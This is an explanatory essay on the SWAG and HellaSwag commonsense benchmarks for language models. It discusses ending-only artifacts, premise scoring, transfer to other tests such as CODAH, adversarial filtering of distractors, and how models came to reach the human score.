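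Tamborrino and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for RoBERTa-large's success without fine-tuning. The model was pretrained on text written by people, so it gives higher probabilities to human writing than to text from a weak generator. This would explain the 60.6%, but as with any zero-shot score, the distractors may have scored lower for their absurd events as well as their clumsy wording.

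### Is it everyday knowledge to reject an absurd ending?

The case against SWAG as a test of everyday knowledge can be set out in four steps:

1. A model without the first sentence cannot reason about what follows from it.
2. BERT-large answers about three quarters of the questions without the first sentence.
3. Right answers to those questions are therefore poor evidence that a model reasons from the context.
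4. Those questions supply most of the points in a high SWAG score, so the score is poor evidence too.

A model that sees only the endings still has some information about the situation to reason about, though it can't use what happened just before. An ending such as "lifts the pan and moves it around to shuffle the eggs" reveals a good deal about the scene, and the subject adds more. Washing one's face with shampoo is absurd if the subject is "The dog" but ordinary if it is "The woman". Sugawara and colleagues found that BERT-large's score fell from 71.7% to 62.1% when they removed the subject along with the first sentence at test time.

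"Three quarters" is also slightly too high, because it includes lucky guesses. If BERT-large had known some answers and guessed blindly on the other questions, it would have needed to know about 66% of the answers to score 74.8%. This is still most of the test, so the argument still holds after both corrections, as long as its conclusion is only about reasoning from the context.

A defender of SWAG can reply that the conclusion is too narrow. Knowing that people don't ride horses using a hose is part of everyday knowledge, and it doesn't require a context. On this view, BERT's ending-only score of 75% could reflect how much it knows about the world.

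Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give the best general argument for this view in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. Schwartz was one of SWAG's creators. They argue that common sense consists largely of default expectations that people constantly rely on, for example that someone who receives a gift will be happy. There are exceptions, such as an unwanted gift, but a model without defaults could not fill in what a text leaves out. Removing every such regularity from a dataset would therefore remove real knowledge along with the accidental clues, and in the extreme case would leave nothing to learn.

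The argument is a good reply to anyone who regards all context-free clues as cheating. But it doesn't show that SWAG measures what its makers intended, which was whether a model can tell what is likely to happen *next*. A model could know that dogs end up in kennels and never wash their own faces without knowing what follows a blow-dry. A test of such general knowledge would still be useful.

The reply also assumes that BERT rejected the distractors because they were absurd, and the shuffling experiment casts doubt on this as a full explanation. "The dog washes her" and "she washes the dog" contain nearly the same words, and only their order makes one of them silly. Restoring the word order of the endings raised the ending-only score by 14.4 points, from 60.4% to 74.8%. Unless BERT could unscramble the shuffled endings, knowledge of who can do what to whom accounts for at most those 14.4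 points, and part of that gain comes from grammar. Absurdities that are clear from the words alone, like the horse and the hose, could account for some of the rest.

The experiment with GPT endings supports the same conclusion. If BERT could reliably recognize absurd events, it should have rejected many of the GPT endings that people rejected. A low score was expected because filtering selects the endings that a model gets wrong, but the same procedure could not produce a low score with SWAG's generator. BERT's success on SWAG must therefore have depended on flaws that were less common in GPT's endings. These could be flaws of wording or cruder absurdities.

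Giving people the ending-only test would be a direct way to separate the two explanations. If they also chose the right ending about 75% of the time, general plausibility could explain BERT's score. If they did much worse, BERT would have to be using clues that people miss. None of the studies of SWAG described here tried this. The nearest substitute is the survey of ESIM+ELMo's mistakes, in which crowd workers often cited both malformed wording and implausibility in any context. The questions that the program answered correctly may have a different mix of these flaws. For HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues suspect that wrong options are often blatantly implausible even without the context.

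### Scoring the words of the context

Tamborrino and colleagues found a way to rank endings that largely ignores how good they are by themselves. Instead of asking how probable each ending is after the first sentence, they asked how probable the first sentence is when that ending follows. They masked its words one at a time, had RoBERTa-large compute the probability of each original word, and added up the logarithms:

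Premise score = Σₖ log P(pₖ | all the other words of the first sentence and the ending)

Here pₖ is the k-th word of the first sentence. The ordinary ending score instead averages over the words of the second sentence, much like the zero-shot scores described earlier.

The premise score always covers the same words, whichever ending follows. A rare word or clumsy phrase in an ending can affect the score only by changing how well the ending helps the model predict the first sentence.

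Bayes' rule shows what this does. For complete texts,

P(context | ending) = P(ending | context) × P(context) / P(ending)

The probability of the context is the same for all four endings, so ranking them by the left-hand side gives the same order as ranking them by P(ending | context) / P(ending). This ratio measures how much the context raises the probability of an ending. Bad wording and general absurdity lower both probabilities, so their effects largely cancel out. The masked-word scores only approximate these probabilities, but the same reasoning applies.

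The endings in this example come from SWAG, and the probabilities are invented. The first sentence is about pouring egg batter into a pan.

| Ending | Probability alone | Probability after the context | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lifts the pan and moves it around to shuffle the eggs (gold) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| drops the tiny pan onto a plate | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 400,000 | 50 |
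| stirs the dough into a kite | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 5 million | 200 |

The gold ending is the most probable both alone and after the context, so a model that sees only the endings and one that also sees the context would both get this question right. Ranking by the ratio selects the kite ending instead, because a cooking scene makes stirring and dough much more likely and the ratio does not penalize nonsense. Premise scoring can therefore underestimate a model on SWAG, where the wrong endings are often on topic but nonsensical.

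RoBERTa-large scored 48.3% with this method, which is 23.3 points above chance. Context-free clues can hardly explain this, so the model did connect contexts with endings. It may have been matching topics, however, since a mention of eggs in an ending makes "egg" easier to guess in the first sentence. The score is therefore weaker evidence that the model understood the scene than that it used the context.

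Premise scoring beat ending scoring on two other tests, by 74.0% to 69.8% on COPA and by 47.8% to 37.4% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday facts. On both of those tests, RoBERTa-large was close to chance when it saw only the answers. On SWAG, ending scoring won by 24.2 points. One would expect this reversal if much of the ordinary SWAG score came from the endings themselves. Tamborrino and colleagues considered the bias so strong that they left SWAG out of their fine-tuning experiments.

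Their results also show that dividing a score neatly into clues and context would be misleading. RoBERTa-large gained 35.6 points over chance from the second sentence alone and 23.3 from premise scoring. These add up to 58.9 points, but the model gained only 47.5 when it scored the endings with the context. Many questions can probably be answered either way, so the quarter of the gain that disappears without the context is not a good estimate of how much the model can do with the context.

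### The conjecture about DeBERTaV3

*DeBERTaV3* attributes the model's gain on SWAG, from 90.8% to 93.4%, to better reasoning and common sense. The clues in the endings support the other explanation mentioned earlier, that pretraining on detecting replaced words helped the model spot machine-written distractors. This is an inference, because *DeBERTaV3* contains no ending-only test on SWAG.

The pretraining procedure masks 15% of the tokens in a human text and replaces each one with a token sampled from a model's probabilities. SWAG's generator similarly sampled its distractors one word at a time, so practice at noticing sampled words could well help a model spot the distractors.

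The two tasks are not identical. In pretraining, at most 15% of the tokens come from a machine, and the network can compare them with the human text on either side, whereas a SWAG distractor is an ending written entirely by a machine. Noticing a replaced word can also take everyday knowledge, as when "pan" has become "lake" in a sentence about frying eggs. The same training could therefore improve both a model's common sense and its ability to detect machine text.

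A comparison with DeBERTa-1.5B, a much larger model trained to fill in missing words, gives the rival explanation some support. Scores on two reading tests, SQuAD 2.0 (which asks questions about Wikipedia passages) and ReCoRD, are F1 scores, which give some credit for answers that partly match the correct one. The other scores are accuracies.

| Test | DeBERTaV3-large | DeBERTa-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
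| SWAG | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| MultiNLI | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| RACE | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| ReCoRD | 92.3 | 94.5 |

SWAG is the only one of these tests on which DeBERTaV3-large is clearly ahead. If it were better at reasoning in general, one would expect it to do at least as well as the larger model on RACE and ReCoRD, but it does worse on both. An unusual ability to rule out machine-written distractors would fit this pattern.

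Other results fit that explanation less well. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, DeBERTaV3-large had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 11.7% for DeBERTa-large. That is a larger relative improvement than on SWAG, and it can't come from spotting machine-written answers, because RTE has none. So the new pretraining helps with more than detecting generated text.

Testing both models on the endings alone would help show why DeBERTaV3-large beats DeBERTa-large by 2.6 points. If it is mainly better at recognizing machine-written endings, it should keep most of that lead when the first sentence is missing. If it is better at working out what happens next, most of the lead should disappear. The lead is about 520 of the 20,006 validation questions, which is enough for such a difference to show up.

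## What models learn from SWAG's training questions

A model may learn most of what it uses to answer SWAG questions, whether clues in the endings or facts about dogs and kennels, during pretraining, and then mainly learn the format during fine-tuning. Or it may learn most of it from SWAG's training questions.

If pretraining matters most, the model should need only a few SWAG questions to score well, and it should also do well on other tests of everyday knowledge. If the training questions matter most, the score should keep rising as more are added, and much of the gain should disappear on questions from another source. A model can learn about style in pretraining and about everyday events in fine-tuning, so neither result would show whether it has everyday knowledge, though an ability that works only on SWAG questions would hardly count.

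### How many examples BERT needed

Zellers and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on SWAG training sets of different sizes. It scored above chance with only 16 questions, and with 64 it passed the 59% accuracy that ESIM+ELMo had reached with the whole training set, which is more than a thousand times as large. But it needed about 16,000 questions to get near the human score, and after that its accuracy levelled off.

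Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) report in *CODAH* that BERT-large scored 75.2% after training on 2,241 SWAG questions and 84.2% after training on all of them, so the other 71,000 or so added nine points. The smaller GPT gained 16.6 points from those additional questions, from 63.6% to 80.2%.

The start of the curve gives some support to the view that BERT's performance comes from pretraining. Sixty-four questions cover very little of everyday life, and probably include nothing about kennels or bumper cars. BERT-large also scored 68.3% zero-shot. Its low accuracy with 16 questions doesn't mean that it knew little, because the vector w, which turns BERT's summary of a text into a score, starts out as random numbers. The first examples have to teach the model how to give an answer at all.

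The rest of the curve is evidence that the training questions matter, since it is hard to see why BERT needed thousands more examples if it already knew what tends to happen next. Zellers and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are "rapid surface learners", which quickly pick up the patterns of a particular dataset. On this view, BERT learns a lot from 64 questions because its vectors already differ between natural and clumsy sentences, and fine-tuning only has to find that difference.

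The curve fits both views because it shows only how fast BERT learned. The later questions may have taught it subtler signs of machine writing, or what people usually do in cooking videos, which is a kind of everyday knowledge. The result for 64 questions is also a best case, because the researchers made ten passes through the training questions and reported the highest validation score. If the experiment were repeated with the endings alone and the score rose just as quickly, the early gains would probably not depend on understanding the context.

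### Format and content

Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, examined whether training on a commonsense dataset teaches a model more than the dataset's format. They used ProtoQA, in which a model must write its own answers to questions such as "Name a vegetable that people like to steam". They trained two language models, GPT-2 and BART, on all 44,964 training examples, and then on the 18,855 whose answers shared no words with the answers in the evaluation set.

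Fine-tuning taught the models answers as well as the format. If it had taught only the format, the smaller set should have worked almost as well as the full set, but models fine-tuned on it did much worse. The number of examples can't explain this, because a set of 17,461 examples that closely resembled the evaluation questions worked as well as the full set. One model learned "cauliflower" from the question about steaming, then gave it, correctly but apparently by luck, as an answer to a question about vegetables as large as a person's head.

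Ma and colleagues also tried Autoprompt, a method that leaves the network unchanged and searches for a few extra words to add to the question. It scored lower than fine-tuning on the full data, but its score barely fell when the training and test answers didn't overlap, which suggests that it mostly drew on what the models had learned in pretraining. A SWAG model chooses endings rather than writing them, so it can't repeat a memorized answer in the same way. It could still learn which kinds of ending tend to be right, and its score would then reflect both pretraining and SWAG's training questions.

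### Training on one test and taking the other

HellaSwag shares SWAG's four-option format and its ActivityNet captions, but replaces the movie captions with passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-large on each dataset and tested it on the other, leaving out any video captions that appeared in either training set.

The SWAG-trained model scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points below a model trained on HellaSwag. On HellaSwag's WikiHow passages it scored 28%, only three points above chance. The HellaSwag-trained model scored 15 points lower on SWAG than the SWAG-trained model did, but it still got 69% on SWAG's movie captions, a source it had not trained on.

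Zellers and colleagues took the 28% score to mean that general commonsense reasoning was "hardly necessary to solve SWAG". People find both tests easy, and they scored 96.5% on the WikiHow questions. If the model had reached its SWAG score the way people do, it should have scored higher than 28%.

The overall score hides a large difference between the two sources, however. About 32% of HellaSwag's validation questions come from ActivityNet and 68% from WikiHow. If the 34.6% reflects this mix, the SWAG-trained model must have scored about 49% on the ActivityNet questions:

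0.32 × 48.6% + 0.68 × 28% ≈ 34.6%

The HellaSwag-trained model scored 54.7% on ActivityNet's video captions and 42.9% on WikiHow's how-to articles. The SWAG-trained model scored only about six points lower on the captions, but 15 points lower on the articles. The caption comparison slightly favors SWAG-trained models, because SWAG's training set covers all the ActivityNet activities and HellaSwag's leaves some out. Even so, training on SWAG seems to have helped BERT answer other questions about filmed scenes, including ones with distractors from a better generator.

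The failure on WikiHow may have causes other than a lack of common sense. A SWAG-trained model has learned to judge a short phrase that follows one sentence, whereas WikiHow contexts run to three sentences and the endings average 41 tokens. HellaSwag is also much harder for BERT-large, which served as its filter model. Even after training on HellaSwag, BERT-large was only 17.9 points above chance on WikiHow, so there was little advantage that could transfer.

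The 69% score on movie captions is just as ambiguous. By training on HellaSwag, BERT may have learned something general about what happens next, or it may have learned from GPT's endings how to spot the cruder mistakes of SWAG's generator. The score is also close to BERT-large's zero-shot score on SWAG, so training on HellaSwag may have added little beyond familiarity with the format.

### Transfer between other commonsense tests

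Difficulty is less of a problem when a model does about equally well on each test after training on it. Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, found five tests for which this was roughly true. They trained an ensemble of RoBERTa models on one test at a time and evaluated it on all five. The tests included HellaSwag but not SWAG. The other four were aNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations; PIQA, about practical tasks; Social IQA, about motives and reactions; and CycIC, which mixes general knowledge with simple logic.

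| Trained on | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
| PIQA | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

In every column, the model did best when it had trained on the same test. Kejriwal and Shen measured the damage as the share of accuracy that a model loses when the training set comes from elsewhere:

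performance loss = (accuracy with same-test training − accuracy with other training) / accuracy with same-test training

Training on aNLI instead of PIQA lowers the PIQA score by only 7%, but a model can get half of PIQA's questions right by guessing. The PIQA-trained model scored 25.6 points above chance and the aNLI-trained model scored 20.2 points above, so 21% of the gain over chance was lost. On HellaSwag, the aNLI-trained model lost 38% of the gain.

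Kejriwal and Shen argue that the difficulty of the tests can't explain these losses, because models trained and tested on the same benchmark all scored between about 75% and 84%. If CycIC were just a hard test, the model trained on it should have scored poorly on it too. They also point out that the breadth of the training data made little difference, since training on the broad HellaSwag was hardly better than training on the narrow PIQA. They think the losses most likely arose because the model learned each dataset's biases.

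This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. A model could do equally well on two tests of different difficulty if the harder one contained more clues. The tests also cover different things, and practice with household tasks may not help with questions about people's motives. The argument doesn't apply to SWAG and HellaSwag, because BERT-large scored 86.7% on SWAG and 46.7% on HellaSwag after training on each.

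All the transferred scores are above chance, so the models had some ability that worked across tests. That ability did not necessarily come from the training questions, since all the models began with the same pretrained RoBERTa networks, which may have supplied most of what they had in common.

### Questions that people wrote to fool BERT

Chen and colleagues built CODAH to find out what a SWAG-trained model would still get wrong. The questions have SWAG's format, but people wrote every part of them, including the wrong endings. The writers, mostly computer science students, typed each question into a website and immediately saw how BERT-base, fine-tuned on SWAG, answered it. Students earned extra credit if their question was valid and the model got it wrong, and the same amount again if a model still got it wrong after training on other people's submissions. The second reward was meant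 to discourage tricks that a model could quickly learn.

One question begins "A man on his first date wanted to break the ice. He". In the correct ending, he makes a corny joke, and in one wrong ending, he throws the ice at the wall. Another question requires adding up two dogs and a cat. The researchers removed ambiguous, faulty and duplicate questions from the original 4,149, which left 2,801, but they kept questions that had not fooled the model. Three people answered a sample of 707 questions with 95.3% accuracy.

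The researchers split CODAH into five parts and tested on each in turn, so a model could train on at most 80% of the questions, or about 2,241.

| Training questions | BERT-large | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG only | 41.3% | 38.1% |
| 20% of CODAH | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| SWAG, then 20% of CODAH | 63.2% | 56.9% |
| 40% of CODAH | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| 80% of CODAH | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| SWAG, then 80% of CODAH | 69.5% | 65.5% |
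| 80% of CODAH, endings only | 52.2% | 53.4% |

With SWAG training alone, BERT-large scored 41.3% on CODAH, less than half its score on SWAG. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the students wrote the questions to fool a smaller version of BERT that had also been trained on SWAG. The model's 67.5% after training on about 2,200 CODAH questions is more informative, because it is 26 points higher than the score after training on 73,546 SWAG questions alone.

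Adding SWAG to the full CODAH training set raised BERT-large's accuracy by only two points. The gain would likely have been larger if SWAG had taught the model much about everyday life that it didn't already know. With only 20% of CODAH, or about 560 questions, adding SWAG raised accuracy by 11.6 points to 63.2%, slightly more than the model reached with 40% of CODAH and no SWAG. All of SWAG's training questions therefore helped about as much as another 560 CODAH questions.

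This pattern would make sense if BERT mainly learned from SWAG how to answer four-option questions, since a model needs to learn the format only once. But it could also arise if the knowledge BERT gained from SWAG overlapped with what it learned from CODAH. Either way, most of what BERT needed for CODAH must have come from pretraining or from CODAH itself.

CODAH has clues in its endings too. BERT-large scored 52.2% when given only the endings, which preserved 64% of the gain over chance it made with the full questions, compared with about 81% on SWAG. Chen and colleagues note that some of these clues involve common sense. In one distractor, a person picks up his phone to tell his mother that he doesn't have his phone, which makes no sense regardless of what happened before.

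They also checked how much of the difference in difficulty came from the amount of training data. When BERT-large trained on the same number of questions from each dataset, it scored 75.2% on SWAG and 67.5% on CODAH, a gap of 7.7 points. With the full SWAG training set, the gap was 16.7 points, so more than half of SWAG's apparent easiness relative to CODAH came from its larger training set.

### A car or a pen

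HellaSwag and CODAH both ask for the best continuation of a text. In *Can Language Representation Models Think in Bets?*, Tang and Kejriwal (2022) instead asked SWAG-trained models which of two items was worth more, such as a car or a pen. A third option was that both items were worth the same, so chance was 33%. The models were the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BigBird (a related model for long texts), which scored between 77% and 85% on SWAG after fine-tuning on it.

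The researchers worded the questions in four ways. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and wording, the SWAG-trained model did not do significantly better than chance. On the two wordings that began "This statement is true", DeBERTa, the best of the four models on SWAG, scored 4% and 8%, and BigBird scored 0% and 4%. Random guessing would have got about a third right, so these models must have systematically chosen wrong options. Perhaps they tended to choose the statement that the two items had the same value.

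Tang and Kejriwal then trained the models on the same kinds of question about other items, such as hotels and cookies. Accuracy on the original items rose to between 92% and 100%. The training set was small and included none of the test items, so they thought it unlikely that the training had taught the models what cars and pens were worth. More likely, the models already knew this from pretraining and needed practice with the format to use it.

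The SWAG-trained models also had to choose bets. In one version, the bettor wins a valuable item if a coin comes up heads and loses a cheap one if it lands tails, and can bet on either side or not at all. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 50%, where chance was again 33%. After the models were trained on bets with the same wording, their accuracy was nearly perfect, but it averaged around 70% when a die or a pack of cards replaced the coin. The bets are a poor test of everyday knowledge because the correct answer depends on assumptions about a stake that the questions never mention.

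The questions about value are fairer, though SWAG's captions have little to do with prices. The experiment also doesn't show whether SWAG training helped or hurt, because the models had already been trained on SWAG when the comparison began. It does show that a model can score 85% on SWAG and still fail to identify a car as more expensive than a pen, even though it can learn to do so from a few examples about other things.

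### Newer evidence on pretraining

The models in these experiments are several years old, but researchers still disagree about how much preparing a model for a benchmark affects its score. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, including HellaSwag. They evaluated each model before and after fine-tuning it on the benchmark's training set.

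Kendall's tau measures how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of the models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, so the share of pairs in the same order rose from 76% to 88%. For models without instruction training, perplexity on new text, measured before fine-tuning, also predicted the ranking afterwards, with a tau of 0.78.

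These results support the view that pretraining explains differences *between* models. When all of them get the same preparation, the ones that were better at predicting text tend to score higher on every benchmark. But the results don't show why the scores are as high as they are. Fine-tuning could teach every model the same clues, and a model with better pretraining might learn them faster.

Zhang and colleagues left SWAG out because more than 20% of the models, most of them small, did not improve after fine-tuning on it. Size alone can't explain the lack of improvement, since GPT and BERT-base are also small and each gained about 18 points from fine-tuning on SWAG. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which may not have been enough for the smallest models.

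*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing models with different mixtures of training data on 20 benchmarks, again including HellaSwag. The average correlation between accuracy after pretraining and accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.59 for a model with a billion parameters and 0.49 for one with 240 million. Pretraining results were a useful but far from complete guide to how a model would do after fine-tuning.

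*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* provides the most direct recent evidence on whether such scores predict performance outside the benchmark. It compares 23 models' scores on HellaSwag and three other commonsense tests with their scores on eight tasks, such as understanding sarcasm or indirect requests, that require unstated knowledge. The commonsense scores were consistently good predictors for only two tasks, one about characters' false beliefs and the other, TRIP, about whether a series of physical events is plausible.

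Part of that relationship could come from some models being better at everything. None of the correlations was statistically significant after adjusting for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, but with only 23 models, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. In a separate check, commonsense scores improved predictions for model families not used to fit the prediction formula, again most clearly for the same two tasks. Of the two, TRIP is closer to SWAG's subject matter, so a SWAG score might help predict how a model handles physical events but not help much in predicting how it handles sarcasm.

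## HellaSwag, the rebuilt version

In 2019, three of SWAG's four creators and two new colleagues built a successor, HellaSwag, to test their view that BERT had solved the SWAG dataset without learning the underlying task. Zellers and colleagues reasoned that if BERT had learned the task, it should also do well on new questions of the same kind that lacked SWAG's clues. They also proposed that researchers keep rebuilding the dataset with better models, and count the task as solved only when they can no longer build a version on which the models do poorly.

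A low score on the new questions would not show how often BERT makes mistakes with ordinary endings, because filtering selects the endings that the filter model gets wrong. An exam made up of questions that a good student once got wrong would make the student look weak too. But filtering can also fail to find enough such endings, as it did with BERT and the endings from SWAG's generator. If it succeeded, it would show that BERT makes many mistakes that people avoid.

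### What changed

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | ActivityNet and movie captions | ActivityNet captions and WikiHow articles |
| Context | One sentence and the start of the next | Up to three sentences |
| Generator | LSTM | GPT |
| Filter model | Four small models combined | BERT-large |
| Human checking | Usually one worker per question | Several rounds, mainly for ActivityNet |
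| Questions | 113,557 | About 70,000 |

Zellers and colleagues collected 80,000 passages from WikiHow, along with the text that followed them, on subjects from making an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. In many of the resulting questions, the model has to choose the next piece of advice rather than the next event. One wrong ending, for example, is that drivers should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

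The researchers trained GPT further on text from each source before using it to write the distractors. For WikiHow they also used nucleus sampling, which at each step excludes the least likely words, whose probabilities add up to 2%, because a single very odd word can derail a randomly generated text. In each round of filtering, they trained a fresh copy of BERT-large to pick the real ending out of four. They assigned nine distractors at a time to each ActivityNet context, as in SWAG, but only five to each WikiHow context, because GPT produced fewer good endings at that length.

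Crowd workers then chose among the real ending and five generated ones. After each round, the researchers kept the three generated endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. They weighted each choice according to the worker's record. They kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts for which they were most confident that people would pick the real ending. This selection partly explains the high human scores on HellaSwag.

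### Why longer endings helped

Before the workers had checked anything, people and BERT-large scored very differently on the two sources.

| Source | Average ending | People | BERT-large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet | 13 tokens | 60% | 25.5% | 34.5 points |
| WikiHow | 41 tokens | 93.5% | 41.1% | 52.4 points |

BERT did no better than guessing on the short endings, but many people also chose wrong answers. Zellers and colleagues suspected that the endings were too short, because an ending three times as long gives the generator three times as many chances to make a noticeable mistake.

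Suppose that each token independently has a 5% chance, an invented figure, of introducing a mistake that a person would notice. A 13-token ending then has a 49% chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of containing at least one mistake, and a 41-token ending has an 88% chance (1 − 0.95⁴¹). A reader could reject all three distractors by spotting mistakes in about 12% of questions with short endings and 68% of questions with long ones.

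Longer endings also help the model. On WikiHow, filtering brought BERT-large's accuracy down to 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. HellaSwag uses two sentences as a compromise. It calls this a "Goldilocks zone", where people can recognize the generated text as nonsense but the best models cannot reliably do so.

Comparing WikiHow with ActivityNet does not isolate the effect of length, because advice and video captions differ in other ways and the human scores for WikiHow cover only two-sentence endings. Still, the WikiHow questions were nearly good enough from the start, while the ActivityNet questions needed several rounds of checking, which raised the human score from 60% to 94%.

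### Scores at launch

Each model in the table trained on HellaSwag's own training questions. The scores are for the test set.

| | Overall | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 31.6% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 33.3% | 36.6% | 31.5% |
| BERT-base | 40.5% | 45.7% | 37.7% |
| OpenAI GPT | 41.7% | 43.8% | 40.5% |
| BERT-large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| People (vote of five) | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

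BERT-large did best even though the researchers had selected the distractors to fool it. Half of the test questions came from kinds of activity or article missing from the training set, and on these it scored 45.0%, compared with 49.7% on the familiar kinds. In one question, a man takes out a stone and explains how to sharpen a knife on it. BERT-large gave a probability of nearly 100% to an ending in which he smooths the stone with the knife.

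Zellers and colleagues also estimated how much computing it would take to reach the human score. They converted the reported training times of existing models into hours on one type of graphics processor, the RTX 2080 Ti, and fitted a line of the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(GPU-hours)

On such a line, each further b points of accuracy require ten times as much computing. Extending the line to the human score gave an estimate of about a billion GPU-hours of pretraining, or more than 100,000 years on a single processor. The forecast assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware. Zellers and colleagues doubted that more data would easily solve the problem, because people rarely write down facts such as how long to wait at a red light. They also warned that a future model might get the answers right by exploiting accidental patterns.

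In a second experiment, meant to simulate a future model, BERT-large answered WikiHow questions filtered with the smaller BERT-base and scored 63%. The HellaSwag paper concluded that a model stronger than the filter would do better but would not solve the task.

### How models reached the human score

Models took about three years to reach the human score on HellaSwag. *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) reports 93.9% for an 11-billion-parameter version of the pretrained network T5, trained on six commonsense datasets together and then on HellaSwag alone. *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 95.94% on the official test, just above the human score of 95.60%.

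Their system combined three models based on DeBERTaV3-large, each with 567 million parameters. They first converted many datasets to multiple-choice form and labeled each example with the name of its dataset, placed at the front. They then trained the network on all the datasets at once to choose the right answers and to fill in masked words, sometimes including the label. Finally, they trained it further on HellaSwag.

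Most of the accuracy came from the starting network, DeBERTaV3-large, which scored 95.1% on the validation questions after training on HellaSwag alone. Adding 40 datasets raised this to 95.6%, and adding a selection of 14 related ones raised it to 96.1%. A small version of T5 also improved only slightly with this method, from 56.6% to 57.7%.

DeBERTaV3 was pretrained to spot replaced words, which may have helped it recognize GPT's endings, as it may have helped with SWAG's. Results on other commonsense tests do not clearly support this explanation. The best version in *Task Compass* beat the much larger T5 on HellaSwag, aNLI and WinoGrande, but scored lower than T5 on three other tests. WinoGrande has no machine-written endings, so at least some of the new model's advantage must come from something else.

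"Human level" is also not known to two decimal places. Zellers and colleagues measured human accuracy on 200 questions from each source and weighted the results by source size. The sampling error is about two points either way, which gives a range of roughly 93.6% to 97.6%. The T5 model's 93.9% falls within this range, so models may have matched people as early as March 2021. The 2022 system's lead of 0.34 points is too small to show that it was better than people.

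The compute forecast was far too high as a guide to what would happen. DeBERTa's pretraining took 20 days on 96 GPUs, or about 46,000 GPU-hours. Even if DeBERTaV3-large needed ten times as much, that would be less than a two-thousandth of the predicted billion, though the GPUs were not the same type. This does not strictly refute the forecast, which applied only if algorithms did not improve, but it shows that such forecasts are of little use in predicting when models will beat a test.

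By 2025, general-purpose models scored nearly as high without any training on HellaSwag's questions. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) measured 92% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 when it was given all four endings and chose the best. Models with one to two billion parameters scored between 41% and 69% when their answers were taken from word probabilities. The test is now most useful for models of that size or smaller. For example, *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used it every 200 training steps to compare models trained on cleaned and uncleaned web text. These models were the size of the smallest GPT-2 and ended at about 31%, roughly what fastText had reached after training on HellaSwag itself.

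Developers still report HellaSwag scores, but normally for the validation questions, because the Ai2 site that hosted the official leaderboard takes no new submissions.

### Rebuilding the test for each generation of models

Zellers and colleagues proposed that once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should collect another dataset in the same format, using the best generator and the best filter model available, and see where models fail. A benchmark would then be a series of datasets, extended as models improve, and a high score on one would be a reason to build the next.

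The plan depends on generators that make mistakes. If a generator writes only sensible continuations, people have no grounds for rejecting them, and the question no longer has one right answer. Zellers and colleagues accepted this, writing that commonsense inference would remain unsolved until text generation was solved. But if fluent generators left researchers unable to build a hard new version, that would not show that a model can reliably choose between a sensible ending and a false one that a person had written with care.

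Rebuilding a dataset this way also takes a lot of computation. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, described earlier, which needs less. Its developers trained RoBERTa once on 6,000 of their 53,000 questions and used it to turn the other 47,000 into vectors. They then had to retrain only small classifiers in each round.

Most objections to the plan concern fairness. A dataset filtered against one model may be unusually hard for that model and its relatives, as Phang and colleagues found with AFLite. When the filter used the same pretrained network as a model they were ranking, that model usually dropped several places and never rose. They found signs of the same problem in ANLI, an inference dataset whose items people wrote to fool a particular model. On the two rounds written against RoBERTa-large, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-large scored well below it.

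HellaSwag's launch results only partly fit this pattern. BERT-large was the filter model and still came first. The smaller BERT-base did worse than GPT on WikiHow, as expected if the filter penalized models related to BERT-large, but better on ActivityNet, which had the same filter. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GPT's left-to-right reading suits longer passages. GPT's score is also hard to interpret, because GPT wrote the distractors. BERT-large's 47.3% is a poor measure of how hard HellaSwag was in general, and Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

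They are less certain about why rankings change when the filter does. The filter may favour some models, or it may leave so many hard questions that every model is close to guessing and chance decides the order. The rankings were more stable on their two commonsense datasets than on the two inference datasets, where the strongest filters left all the models with similar scores. They suggest that filtering with several different models might make the result fairer, but it would still favour questions on which people disagree. For such questions, they recommend asking models to predict how human answers are distributed instead of marking one answer as correct. They do not reject adversarial datasets altogether.

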